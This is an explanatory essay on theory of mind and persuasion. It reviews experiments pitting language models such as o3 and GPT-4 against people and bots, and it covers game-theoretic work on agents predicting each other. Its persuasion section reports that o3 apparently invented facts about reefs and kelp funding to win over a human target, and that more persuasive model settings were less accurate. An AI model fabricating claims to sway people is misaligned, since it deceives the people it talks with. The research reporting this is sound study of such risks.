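Against the bot, both differences between people and o3 are far too large to be due to chance. With human targets, o3 did significantly better than people only when it could see the target's knowledge and values. When these were hidden, the differences (p = 0.10 and p = 0.58) could easily be due to chance.

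Moore and colleagues conclude that an agent can be good at persuasion without planning theory of mind, because o3 persuaded well but showed no sign of planning theory of mind. They think people have a causal theory of mind and o3 has only an associative one.

### Why o3 lost to the bot

When the bot's mind was hidden, people asked it an average of 6.1 questions per game and disclosed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 questions and disclosed 5.3 facts. In one game, o3 began by praising proposal A for speeding up development and raising trust. It later learned that the bot disliked both effects, but it couldn't take the facts back.

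So o3 tended to speak before it knew enough, but it is less clear that it lacked a causal understanding of the target. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 could win the shown games by matching facts to the target's preferences. But B's advantages also matched those preferences, and mentioning them would have lost the game. To win 65% of the time, o3 must often have worked out which attractive facts to leave out. That seems to require some understanding of how a new belief would change the target's choice. Moore and colleagues come close to saying this when they say that o3 was excellent at calculating what to disclose but failed at finding out someone's mental states.

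They also list other possible reasons for the failure, including that the models plan poorly over several steps and are poorly suited to such an uncooperative partner. Language models learn mostly from conversations in which people volunteer relevant information, and the bot never did. The bot also relied on another language model, GPT-4o, to recognise questions and disclosures. A person checked 74 messages and found that GPT-4o had missed 8 of the 34 that contained a disclosure.

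The human results are also puzzling, because people did no better when they could see from the start what the bot knew and wanted. If they had been winning by finding this out, seeing it should have helped. Some people never won, and a few won every game. The experiment shows that some adults can plan this way, but not that most can.

OpenAI's earlier o1-preview had the same weakness in the 2025 study, where people beat it by 11 percentage points when the bot's mind was hidden. But o3 is more than a year and a half old, and much more capable models have replaced it. Its 6% is one model's result, so it isn't evidence of a limit on language models in general.

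### How o3 won with people

Moore and colleagues worked out what the bot would have chosen after hearing the same facts as each human target. In the hidden games with assigned values, o3 persuaded the human targets in 51% of games, but the facts it disclosed would have persuaded the bot in only 2%. Human persuaders succeeded in 34% of games, and their facts would also have persuaded the bot in 2%, so neither o3 nor the humans were winning by carefully selecting facts.

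The targets weren't necessarily fooled. With assigned values, they made the same choice as the bot would have in 61% of games, a different but equally good one, given what they knew, in 20%, and a better one for themselves in 19%. When two proposals tie, the bot keeps its first choice, whereas a person may agree to the other one to be helpful, so some of what the experiment counts as persuasion may be ordinary goodwill.

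Human targets can also respond to claims that the bot would ignore. o3 had information only on whether each proposal would raise or lower things like ocean energy production or the health of marine life. In one game played with the target's own values, o3 wrote that proposal B's turbines would act as artificial reefs and that 2% of the project's revenue would pay for restoring kelp and coral. It seems to have made up these details, and the target chose B.

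In another game, the target said the health of the oceans mattered most, and o3 immediately talked about reefs growing around the turbines. It was responding to what the target wanted, even though it hadn't asked. The experiments therefore show that a persuader can do well without the planning that the bot required, but not that it can do well while ignoring the other person's mind.

The evidence from human targets is also thin. Moore and colleagues kept only 184 of 413 games with assigned values and 146 of 422 with targets' own values. They removed some because a player had dropped out, but most because the target's first choice didn't fit the values the target was supposed to have. In the games with targets' own values, this second rule removed about three quarters of o3's completed games but about half of those with human persuaders. Targets made that choice before reading any messages,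 so the persuaders can't have caused the difference, and the two groups of targets may not have been alike. With the excluded games put back, o3 did significantly better than people in the hidden games with targets' own values as well. The general pattern probably holds, but a figure like 94% of 18 games is very uncertain.

### Changing beliefs without talking

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested newer models on a task in which the planner changes characters' beliefs by acting, in effect the Sally–Anne test in reverse. The planner can move objects and send characters in and out of rooms. To make Liam falsely believe that Ava is in the break room, for example, it could let him see her there, send him out, and then move her. Some goals are second order, such as making one character wrong about what another believes. Others combine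 up to three such goals, all of which the planner has to achieve.

The best model, GPT-5, succeeded on about 80% of the 600 tasks and about 80% of the 440 that involved false beliefs. On those 440, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 48% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 34%. Two older, smaller Claude models almost never succeeded. The human participants scored between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They used a click-and-drag display and had to pass two easy versions of the task to take part.

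This shows that a language model can plan a series of actions to change what someone believes. But the planner never had to find out what anyone already thought, because it directed the characters' movements, they always obeyed, and it could work out what each one had seen. The task is closer to the MindGames version in which o3 did well than to the one in which it failed. It also doesn't test whether a planner understands desires, because the characters had none.

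Every model did better at creating true beliefs than false ones, which Slater and colleagues call a positive sign for safety. People showed the same difference, and the likely reason is that creating a false belief takes more work, because the planner has to control both what a character sees and what they don't. The difference was also much smaller for GPT-5, so it may not last.

GPT-5's answers to questions about beliefs poorly predicted whether it could produce beliefs in others. On the false-belief tasks, it achieved 74 goals by acting even though it had answered questions about the same situation wrongly, and it failed to achieve 62 goals even though it had answered correctly.

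### Whether it helps to know who someone is

A persuader could also learn about the target in advance. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported an experiment in which 900 people debated online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents were given basic facts about the participant they were debating, such as age, education and politics. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that the participant would move towards its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent who didn't have them, which would raise a 30% chance to about 44%. Without the facts, GPT-4 was not significantly better than a human opponent.

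The result suggests that personal information made the difference, but the estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 161%, so the information may have added little. It didn't significantly help human debaters.

*Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2025) announced a much larger study, in which nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Personalisation added less than one percentage point to the change in people's views. The most effective of eight instructions to the models was to provide as many relevant facts as possible. Telling a model to listen to the person's experiences before arguing, as some canvassers do, was less effective than just telling it to persuade. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

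Both studies are consistent with a small benefit from personal information. Age and party are also poor substitutes for knowing what someone thinks about the question. In a conversation, even a model without a profile can read the person's replies, so these experiments measure how much a profile adds to what the model can learn from those replies. They don't compare a persuader who pays attention to the other person with one who doesn't.

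### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders who had strong incentives to succeed. The experts included the best performers from an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them and could win prizes of up to £1,000. After a text conversation of about 14 minutes, people rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale.

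The table shows how much more their agreement rose than that of people who had chatted with a language model about something non-political.

| Persuader | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | about 9.7 |
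| AI without these limits | 13.9 |

Coached debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but this didn't significantly improve their results. The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write roughly as briefly and slowly as the debaters had.

The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the limited one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage comes mainly from supplying a lot of information quickly. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well than the number of all claims, and people could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

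The number of claims can't be all that mattered, however, because the coached debaters were as persuasive as the limited AI, which made more than twice as many. Coaching raised the debaters' average by 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies that they made between four and five per conversation. They may have chosen points to suit the listener, but better writing or a more human manner could also explain their success.

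Human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. But the persuaders chose their own approach, and may have turned to stories and questions when facts weren't working.

The volume explanation doesn't fit MindGames well. In Moore and colleagues' own analysis, persuaders who disclosed more facts did not win significantly more often, and in the games with assigned values, longer messages were associated with less success. These results don't support their suggestion that o3 succeeded with people partly by flooding them with information. The explanation probably fits poorly because a MindGames persuader has only nine facts, some of which favour a rival proposal, whereas someone arguing about immigration has an almost unlimited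 supply and can leave out whatever helps the other side.

Moore and colleagues expect tailored arguments to matter more with people who think carefully about what they read, and suggest that humans might persuade such people better than models like o3 do. Hackenburg and colleagues' results allow a rough check. The AI was more persuasive than humans with both groups, by 5.4 points with people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points with those who knew less. The difference is in the direction that Moore and colleagues predict, although knowledge of an issue isn't the same as careful thought.

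The AI also did better at raising money. After talking to Claude Opus 4.6, people gave an average of 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than people who had chatted about something else. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 7 pence. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven recent models with over 19,000 people and found that they were more persuasive than campaign advertisements, with the Claude models the most persuasive.

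### How long the effects last

Much of this persuasion wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on willingness to donate again.

The AI kept about 14% of its original effect and the human persuaders about 5%, though Hackenburg and colleagues had some reason to expect the AI's effect to fade faster. Views that people change without much thought tend not to last, and the AI's long, quick messages may have left people little time to think of objections. Both remaining effects were so small that these percentages are very uncertain, but they provide no evidence that the AI's persuasion was more superficial.

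### Adding a model of the other person's mind

Another way to test whether mindreading helps is to build it into a persuader. *ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2025) did this with two small language models. Before each message, the persuader lists three likely objections to its claim. A separate network then estimates from the conversation how strongly the target agrees with each objection. Reinforcement learning trains the persuader by rewarding each message that moves the target towards the claim.

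The full system beat the same model trained without these additions in 13 of 18 combinations of persuader, target and topic. The average shift in agreement rose from 14.6 to 17.5 points for the first persuader and from 21.8 to 24.4 for the second. The benefit was larger in long conversations. By the tenth turn, the full version of the first persuader was more than 10 points ahead, because the version without the additions had stopped making progress after about three turns.

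Han and colleagues also tested which parts mattered, using one persuader and the target model it had trained with.

| Version of the persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| No training | 8.4 |
| Trained, with no information about the target | 14.7 |
| Trained, with likely objections only | 11.9 |
| Trained, with objections and estimated attitudes | 19.2 |
| Trained, with objections and the target's actual attitudes | 19.4 |

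The persuader did worse with a list of objections than without one, unless it also knew which objections the target took seriously. One explanation is that it spent time answering worries the target didn't have. Estimates of which objections mattered to the target were nearly as useful as the target's real answers. But a good description of the target's mind was apparently not enough on its own, because the same information barely helped models that hadn't trained with it. GPT-4o improved from 10.2 to 11.7 points, and the untrained version of the small model got slightly worse.

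This is some of the clearest evidence that modelling a target's beliefs can improve persuasion, but the targets were language models instructed to start out opposed. Han and colleagues checked that people reading a conversation could usually infer the target's stated level of agreement. That makes the targets' answers more credible but doesn't show that the same arguments would persuade a person.

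Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Think Thrice Before You Speak*, gave a small model a library of earlier persuasive conversations, labelled with what the listener wanted and believed. The model finds similar cases and uses them to infer whether the current listener is willing, then why, and then to choose a kind of argument. With the library, its accuracy rose from 50% to 73% for willingness and from 39% to 55% for beliefs. GPT-5 without the library scored 72% for willingness and 22% for beliefs.

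The comparison on beliefs probably exaggerates the difference between GPT-5 and the smaller model. In one example, the listener doubts that studying online privacy is relevant to a job improving rural internet access. GPT-5 answered that the listener thought studying privacy was unnecessary and preferred to concentrate on the infrastructure. Ma and colleagues count this as a failure because the label is that he is uncertain about the benefit. The library contains many such labels, so the smaller model could learn the annotators' phrasing as well as how to read people.

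Six volunteers then talked to both systems. Annotators compared the conversations and judged the smaller model more persuasive 43% of the time and GPT-5 26% of the time, with the rest tied. Nobody measured whether the volunteers changed their minds. A better test would use one persuader with fixed limits on length and speed, give it either the listener's actual objections or someone else's, and measure how much each listener's opinion changed.

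## Agents who predict each other

A persuader's task changes when the listener is also trying to work out what the persuader intends. Poker players, rival shopkeepers and drivers at a junction are regularly in this position. Each one's best choice depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects them to do.

### Two thirds of the average

Economists study this kind of reasoning with a simple game. Everyone in a room writes down a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. A player who expects the others to pick at random expects an average of 50, so she guesses 33.3. If she thinks the others will all reason that far, she guesses 22.2. After *n* steps of this kind her guess is

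*guess* = 50 × (2/3)ⁿ

which gets closer and closer to 0. If everyone picks 0, nobody can gain by switching, so 0 for everyone is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which each player's choice is the best reply to the rest. It is the only one in this game.

A player needs only an expectation about numbers to guess 33.3. Guessing 22.2 takes first-order theory of mind, because it depends on what she thinks the others expect. Guessing 14.8 takes second-order theory of mind, because it depends on what she thinks they believe about each other's expectations.

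In *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), Nagel ran this game with 67 people in groups of 15 to 18, for a prize of about $13. Their first guesses averaged 36.7, so the best guess was about 25. Almost half the guesses were close to 33 or 22, and no more than 10% of players seemed to have reasoned three or more steps. Nobody chose the equilibrium, 0, and a player who did would have lost to one who stopped after two steps and guessed about 22.

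Each group played four rounds and saw the results after each one. The median guess fell from around 33 to 10 or less, but apparently not because people learned to reason more deeply. When Nagel measured each guess from the previous round's average instead of from 50, people were still mostly taking about two steps. A simpler rule, which requires no thought about anyone else's mind, accounts for much of the change. If a player's guess was not as far below the previous round's average as the winning number was, she tended to go further below the new average in the next round. If her guess was too far below, she tended to go less far. About 73% of the changes by players who hadn't just won fitted this rule.

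### Why deeper thinkers don't guess 0

In the formula above, a player who takes three steps assumes that everyone else takes exactly two. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, assume instead that each player thinks she has reasoned further than everyone else but knows that the others vary. The share of people who take *k* steps is

*f*(*k*) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / *k*!

where τ is the average number of steps. If τ is 1.5, about 22% of people choose at random, 33% take one step, 25% take two and 13% take three. A two-step player sees only the first two groups, which she takes to be 40% and 60% of her opponents. She therefore expects an average of 40 and guesses 26.7. A three-step player guesses 23.9. Further steps make less and less difference, and the guess never falls below about 22. That is the right place to stop, since the whole group's average is 33.5 and two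 thirds of that is 22.3.

Camerer and colleagues estimated τ for many groups from their average guesses. The last column of the table gives two thirds of each average.

| Group | Average guess | Estimated steps (τ) | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 37.9 | 1.0 | 25.3 |
| 80-year-olds | 37.0 | 1.1 | 24.7 |
| US high school students | 32.5 | 1.6 | 21.7 |
| Economics PhDs | 27.4 | 2.3 | 18.3 |
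| Portfolio managers | 24.3 | 2.8 | 16.2 |
| Caltech students | 23.0 | 3.0 | 15.3 |
| Game theorists | 19.1 | 3.7 | 12.7 |

Across 24 datasets, including some variants of the game, the mean estimate was 1.61 steps and the median 1.30. A value of about 1.5 also fitted many games with quite different rules. Game theorists most often guessed 0, but even among them a guess of 13 would have done better.

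These figures show how many steps of reasoning people took, which may be fewer than they could take. *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels* reports an experiment on the same game in which the number of steps people took depended on how sophisticated they thought their opponents were. A guess of 22 may come from someone who worked out the equilibrium and correctly judged that the other players hadn't.

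### What another order is worth

In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) tested how much each order of theory of mind helps by making simulated agents compete with each other. For example, two agents might be playing rock, paper, scissors, and both might have mostly played paper so far.

- A zero-order agent expects his opponent to carry on playing paper, so he plays scissors.
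- A first-order agent realises that she probably expects paper from him and will play scissors, so he plays rock.
- A second-order agent thinks she will expect him to answer her paper with scissors. She should then play rock, so he plays paper.

An agent can also use any order below his highest, and he learns from experience which one predicts his opponent best.

The agents played four games, including a five-move version of rock, paper, scissors and a bidding game that lasted several rounds. In all four, first-order and second-order agents clearly beat opponents limited to lower orders, but a third order added little. In games with only three moves, this is partly because a third-order agent chooses among four predictions, at least two of which must be the same. That can't be the whole reason, because the pattern also appeared in games with more moves. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2014),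 in *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind*, found similar diminishing returns when agents traded with each other.

The agents predicted each other by simulation, which worked well because they were all built alike. People differ more, so each extra order of theory of mind adds another chance to be wrong about how the other person thinks. A third order is therefore probably worth even less among people.

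### Rock, paper, scissors against a program

Brockbank and Vul (2024) tested how well people predict an opponent by having 218 people each play 300 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against one of seven programs. Each program followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, so anyone who knew the rule could have won about nine rounds in ten. When the program's move depended only on its own last move or the player's, people won between 57.9% and 66.5% of rounds. When it depended on who had won the last round, they won about 40%. Against the most complicated program, whose move also depended on how it had last changed its move, they won 34.1%, no better than chance.

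They might have failed to think of the right rule, to confirm it, or to act on it. Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition*, using an artificial player built on the language model GPT-4o. The player proposes explanations of its opponent's play in words, keeps those that predict well, and uses them to choose its moves. Its results resembled people's against six of the seven programs. The exception was a program that copied its opponent's last move. People exploited this program easily, but the artificial player misread it.

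When the researchers told the artificial player the rule its opponent followed, it won more than 80% of rounds against every program except the most complicated one. It did nearly as well when it had to pick the right rule from a list of seven. So it could usually test and use a rule, but it had trouble coming up with one. Having it consider more explanations barely helped, and making the explanations more varied made it do worse. A hint to watch whether the opponent's changes depended on who had won the last round helped much more, raising its win rate against two of the programs to 67% and 72%.

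People may have the same difficulty, but Cross and colleagues have not yet tested the hints on people. The part of the artificial player that proposes explanations is called its theory of mind module, but the programs had no beliefs or desires, and a player needed to find the rule they followed. Someone looking for a plan that a person might follow could easily miss a rule that no person would choose.

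A cleverer player would find more of these rules and take more steps when they were worth taking, but some obstacles to mutual prediction don't depend on how clever the players are.

### An agent who defies predictions

The philosopher Michael Scriven argued that some choices are unpredictable however much the predictor knows. Suppose Ruth is trying to predict whether Omar will take the bus or wait for the next train, and Omar wants above all to prove her wrong. The argument of Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, then runs as follows:

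1. Omar knows all the information Ruth is using, and can work out what it implies before he has to choose.
2. If it implied that he would take the bus, he would work this out and wait for the train.
3. If it implied that he would wait, he would take the bus.
4. So her information either implies a false prediction or doesn't imply one at all.

Ruth gains nothing by keeping her prediction secret, because Omar can derive it for himself. Nor does it help her to expect defiance and reverse her answer, because he will copy whatever answer she finally reaches. A bystander might predict that Omar will do the opposite of what Ruth expects. But if Omar also wants to prove the bystander wrong, and knows what the bystander knows, the same argument applies. (With only two options, he can't defeat both of them if they disagree.)

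In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson identified a gap in the argument. Ruth needs enough time to finish her calculation, and Omar needs enough time to repeat it, but each calculation has to cover the other. Suppose it takes a minute longer to work out what someone will conclude than that person spends thinking. Then Ruth and Omar can't both finish, however much time each has. If Ruth has ten minutes and Omar has five, only she finishes, and her prediction is right. If he has ten and she has five, only he finishes, and she fails to predict him.

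For every predictor there may still be a possible agent who could escape prediction, and for every agent a possible predictor who could succeed. Scriven needs a single agent whom no possible predictor could predict, and the existence of such an agent doesn't follow from the first claim. Giving the agent, Omar, unlimited time doesn't help the argument, because the predictor, Ruth, could have unlimited time too, and if both kept going until they had finished, neither would ever finish.

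Lewis and Richardson say they find no reason to believe that both could finish, and there is also good reason to think that they couldn't both do so. If Ruth has made a faultless calculation from complete information, her answer is true, so Omar can't have copied her calculation and then done the opposite.

A predictor who thinks fast enough and keeps her prediction secret can therefore beat an agent like Omar. But if she has to tell him her prediction, he can defy it without calculating anything, however intelligent she is. An agent can also learn of a prediction without being told. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurer turns down a driver with a terrible record. The driver realises that the insurer expects another accident, takes more care, and doesn't have one.

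### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Public forecasts face this problem whenever they affect what people do. Imagine that the rail company announces what share *p* of stranded commuters will take the bus. The higher the forecast, the more crowded the bus sounds, so the fewer people take it:

*share who take the bus* = 0.7 − 0.4*p*

If the company forecasts that 70% will take the bus, only 42% do. If it corrects its next forecast to 42%, about 53% do. But if it forecasts 50%, then 50% do, so the forecast is correct even though it affects how many people take the bus.

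In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it, as long as their response changes with the forecast without sudden jumps. If the forecast is that 0% of people will act, the share who act can't be lower than predicted, and if the forecast is 100%, the share can't be higher. So for at least one forecast from 0% to 100%, the share who act must equal the share predicted.

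If a single agent always defies a yes-or-no forecast of whether he will act, his response jumps from acting to refusing when the forecast changes from "no" to "yes", so neither forecast can be right. Giving a probability doesn't necessarily help. If Omar takes the bus whenever the forecast probability that he will take it is 50% or less, and otherwise waits, every forecast is wrong.

Scriven thought an agent could defy a forecast of how often he will do something as easily as a forecast of a single action. If the forecast is *r*% of the time, he can do it (100 − *r*)% of the time. This fails when *r* is 50, because the agent then does what the forecast said. To defy every forecast, he needs a policy in which how often he acts jumps abruptly at some value of *r*.

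A public forecast can be easier to get right for a crowd than for any of its members. Suppose each commuter takes the bus only if the forecast share of commuters taking it is below some personal limit, and these limits are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Each person switches at a different point, so the total changes smoothly as the forecast changes, and a forecast of 50% comes true because half the commuters have limits above it.

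To publish an accurate forecast, a forecaster has to know how people will respond to it, and can't learn this from records of unpublished forecasts. There may also be more than one accurate forecast. If savers withdraw their money only when they expect most other savers to do so, a forecast that nobody will withdraw and a forecast that everybody will can each come true. A bank regulator who publishes either one will be right, but will also have helped cause the outcome.

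### Opponents who never learn to predict each other

Two people can also make each other's predictions fail without meaning to, by pursuing their own interests. Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved this in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), using a game called matching pennies. Every day, players A and B each show a coin, heads or tails. A wins if the coins match, and B wins otherwise. The prizes are treats, such as an ice cream or a bag of crisps, and neither player knows exactly how much the other likes each one.

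Foster and Young start with players who care only about the current round. If A is confident that B will play tails, he plays tails for certain. If B predicts well, she expects this and plays heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. So they can't both predict well unless at least one of them is choosing at random.

But a perfectly rational player chooses at random only if both options look exactly equally good. Suppose that losing is worth nothing to B, that a cola is worth 1.02 points when she beats A's heads, and that crisps are worth 1 point when she beats his tails. If *q* is the probability she gives to heads from A, her options are equally good only when

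1.02*q* = 1 − *q*

which means that *q* must be exactly 1/2.02, or about 0.495. Her value of *q* depends on her initial beliefs and the moves so far, and by any given round there are only finitely many sequences of moves that could have occurred. Her tastes could be any of infinitely many numbers, so the probability that one of these forecasts exactly fits them is zero. In practice she always has a favourite, however slight, and always plays it. The same is true of A, so in every round at least one of them predicts badly.

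The theorem extends this to players who plan ahead, which is much harder to prove. It applies to two-player games under these conditions:

- Each player has a finite number of options, and apart from small random differences in their payoffs, one player's gain is the other's loss.
- In every equilibrium of the game without those differences, both players give every option some chance.
- The differences come from a continuous range. Chance fixes them once, before play begins, and each player knows only her own payoffs.
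- Both players are perfectly rational, care less about later rounds than earlier ones, and learn about each other only by watching each other's moves.

If the random differences are small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other. A player learns to predict if the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the true ones shrinks to zero. The result holds for any starting beliefs and any method of learning. Nothing happens except the players' own moves, so they aren't missing news about the outside world, as researchers were when they tried to predict families' lives.

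An outsider may still be able to forecast how many heads the players will play over the next year, even though the players keep mispredicting each other's next move. If each player assumes that the other will keep playing heads as often as in the past, and replies accordingly, their overall frequencies settle at the equilibrium.

The result also depends heavily on perfect rationality. A perfectly rational player who thinks heads is better by 0.01 points always plays it, but in the formula for noisy rationality, a player with β = 10 plays it only 52.5% of the time. An opponent who forecasts a probability of about a half will be nearly right. Real people make mistakes and hardly notice tiny differences, so they may be easier to predict in this sense than the players in the theorem.

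### Beliefs with a grain of truth

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had reached a more hopeful conclusion in 1993. Their players begin with a probability for each strategy the opponent might be using, where a strategy is a complete plan for every situation in the game. They update these probabilities by Bayes' rule as they watch the opponent's moves, and always choose the best reply. Suppose each player gives some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is really using, a condition economists call a "grain of truth". Then, with probability one, both will learn to predict each other.

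From 1997 onwards, John Nachbar argued that this condition is very hard to meet in games like matching pennies. Foster and Young explain why with an example. Suppose each player thinks the other is tossing a biased coin, and is unsure only about the bias. Whatever bias a player estimates, her best reply is nearly always to play heads for certain or tails for certain, and it changes as her estimate does. So neither player is tossing a coin, and neither has considered the strategy the other is actually using. Considering more strategies may not help, because the best reply to a wider range of strategies can also lie outside that range. Nachbar argued that it is difficult to find any plausible set of beliefs that avoids this.

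Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein found a set of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about which strategies in the set other agents will use. They used an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A program can query it for the probability that another program will produce a given output, even if that other program also consults the oracle. A program that behaves like Omar could query whether it is likely to output 1 and then do the opposite, which would contradict any fixed answer. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) avoids this by letting the oracle answer at random. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and there is no contradiction.

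*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that agents with access to such an oracle can have a grain of truth about each other, even when they are equally powerful. The agents have to be Bayesian and consider every environment that a program with the oracle could produce, including ones that contain agents like themselves.

This doesn't contradict Foster and Young. Their theorem covers *almost* all payoffs from a continuous range, and the payoffs that a program can specify exactly are such a tiny part of that range that the theorem can hold without covering them.

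No ordinary computer could run these agents exactly. A program can at best approximate some reflective oracle's answers more and more closely, and the remaining error is never known. The result therefore shows that agents can consistently hold accurate beliefs about each other's reasoning, but not that any real agents could work those beliefs out. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the solution to a wide class of games with several stages, including games whose rules the players don't know. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), the 2016 solution is for "decoupled" agents, which treat their own choices as separate from the world they are predicting. Both 2025 papers also develop agents that predict their own behaviour.

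### Choosing at random

An agent who doesn't want others to predict him can choose at random, which is easier than repeating their calculations. If he picks among *n* options with a fair die, a predictor will be right only one time in *n*, however intelligent she is and whatever she knows about him. Scriven points out that defying a known prediction works better, because it always succeeds. But the advantage over choosing at random shrinks as the number of options grows. With two options, defiance raises the chance of avoiding prediction from 50% to 100%, but with ten it does so only from 90% to 100%.

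An agent who randomises hides what he will do next but not how he will decide, so a predictor can still correctly predict that he'll roll a die. Lewis and Richardson observe that randomising makes a person only as unpredictable as the best random device he can find. He needs a device because people are bad at inventing random sequences. De Weerd and colleagues cite evidence that people don't play rock, paper, scissors at random, which an observant opponent can exploit.

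Randomising protects a player in a contest but gives her no advantage. Someone who chooses rock, paper or scissors at random, with equal probability, wins a third of the rounds on average against anyone, including an opponent who always plays rock. In programming competitions for the game, this strategy earned only an average score. The program that won in 2000 looked for patterns in its opponents' moves and allowed for the possibility that they were doing the same to it.

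Randomising can also leave an agent worse off when the options aren't equally good. Suppose the bus is worth 10 points to Omar and waiting for the train is worth 4. If Ruth knows the odds he is using and always predicts the likelier option, he should toss a coin only if surprising her is worth more than 6 points to him. Scriven sets the same condition for counting someone as determined to defy predictions. On an ordinary evening Omar just wants to get home, so he takes the bus, as Ruth predicts.
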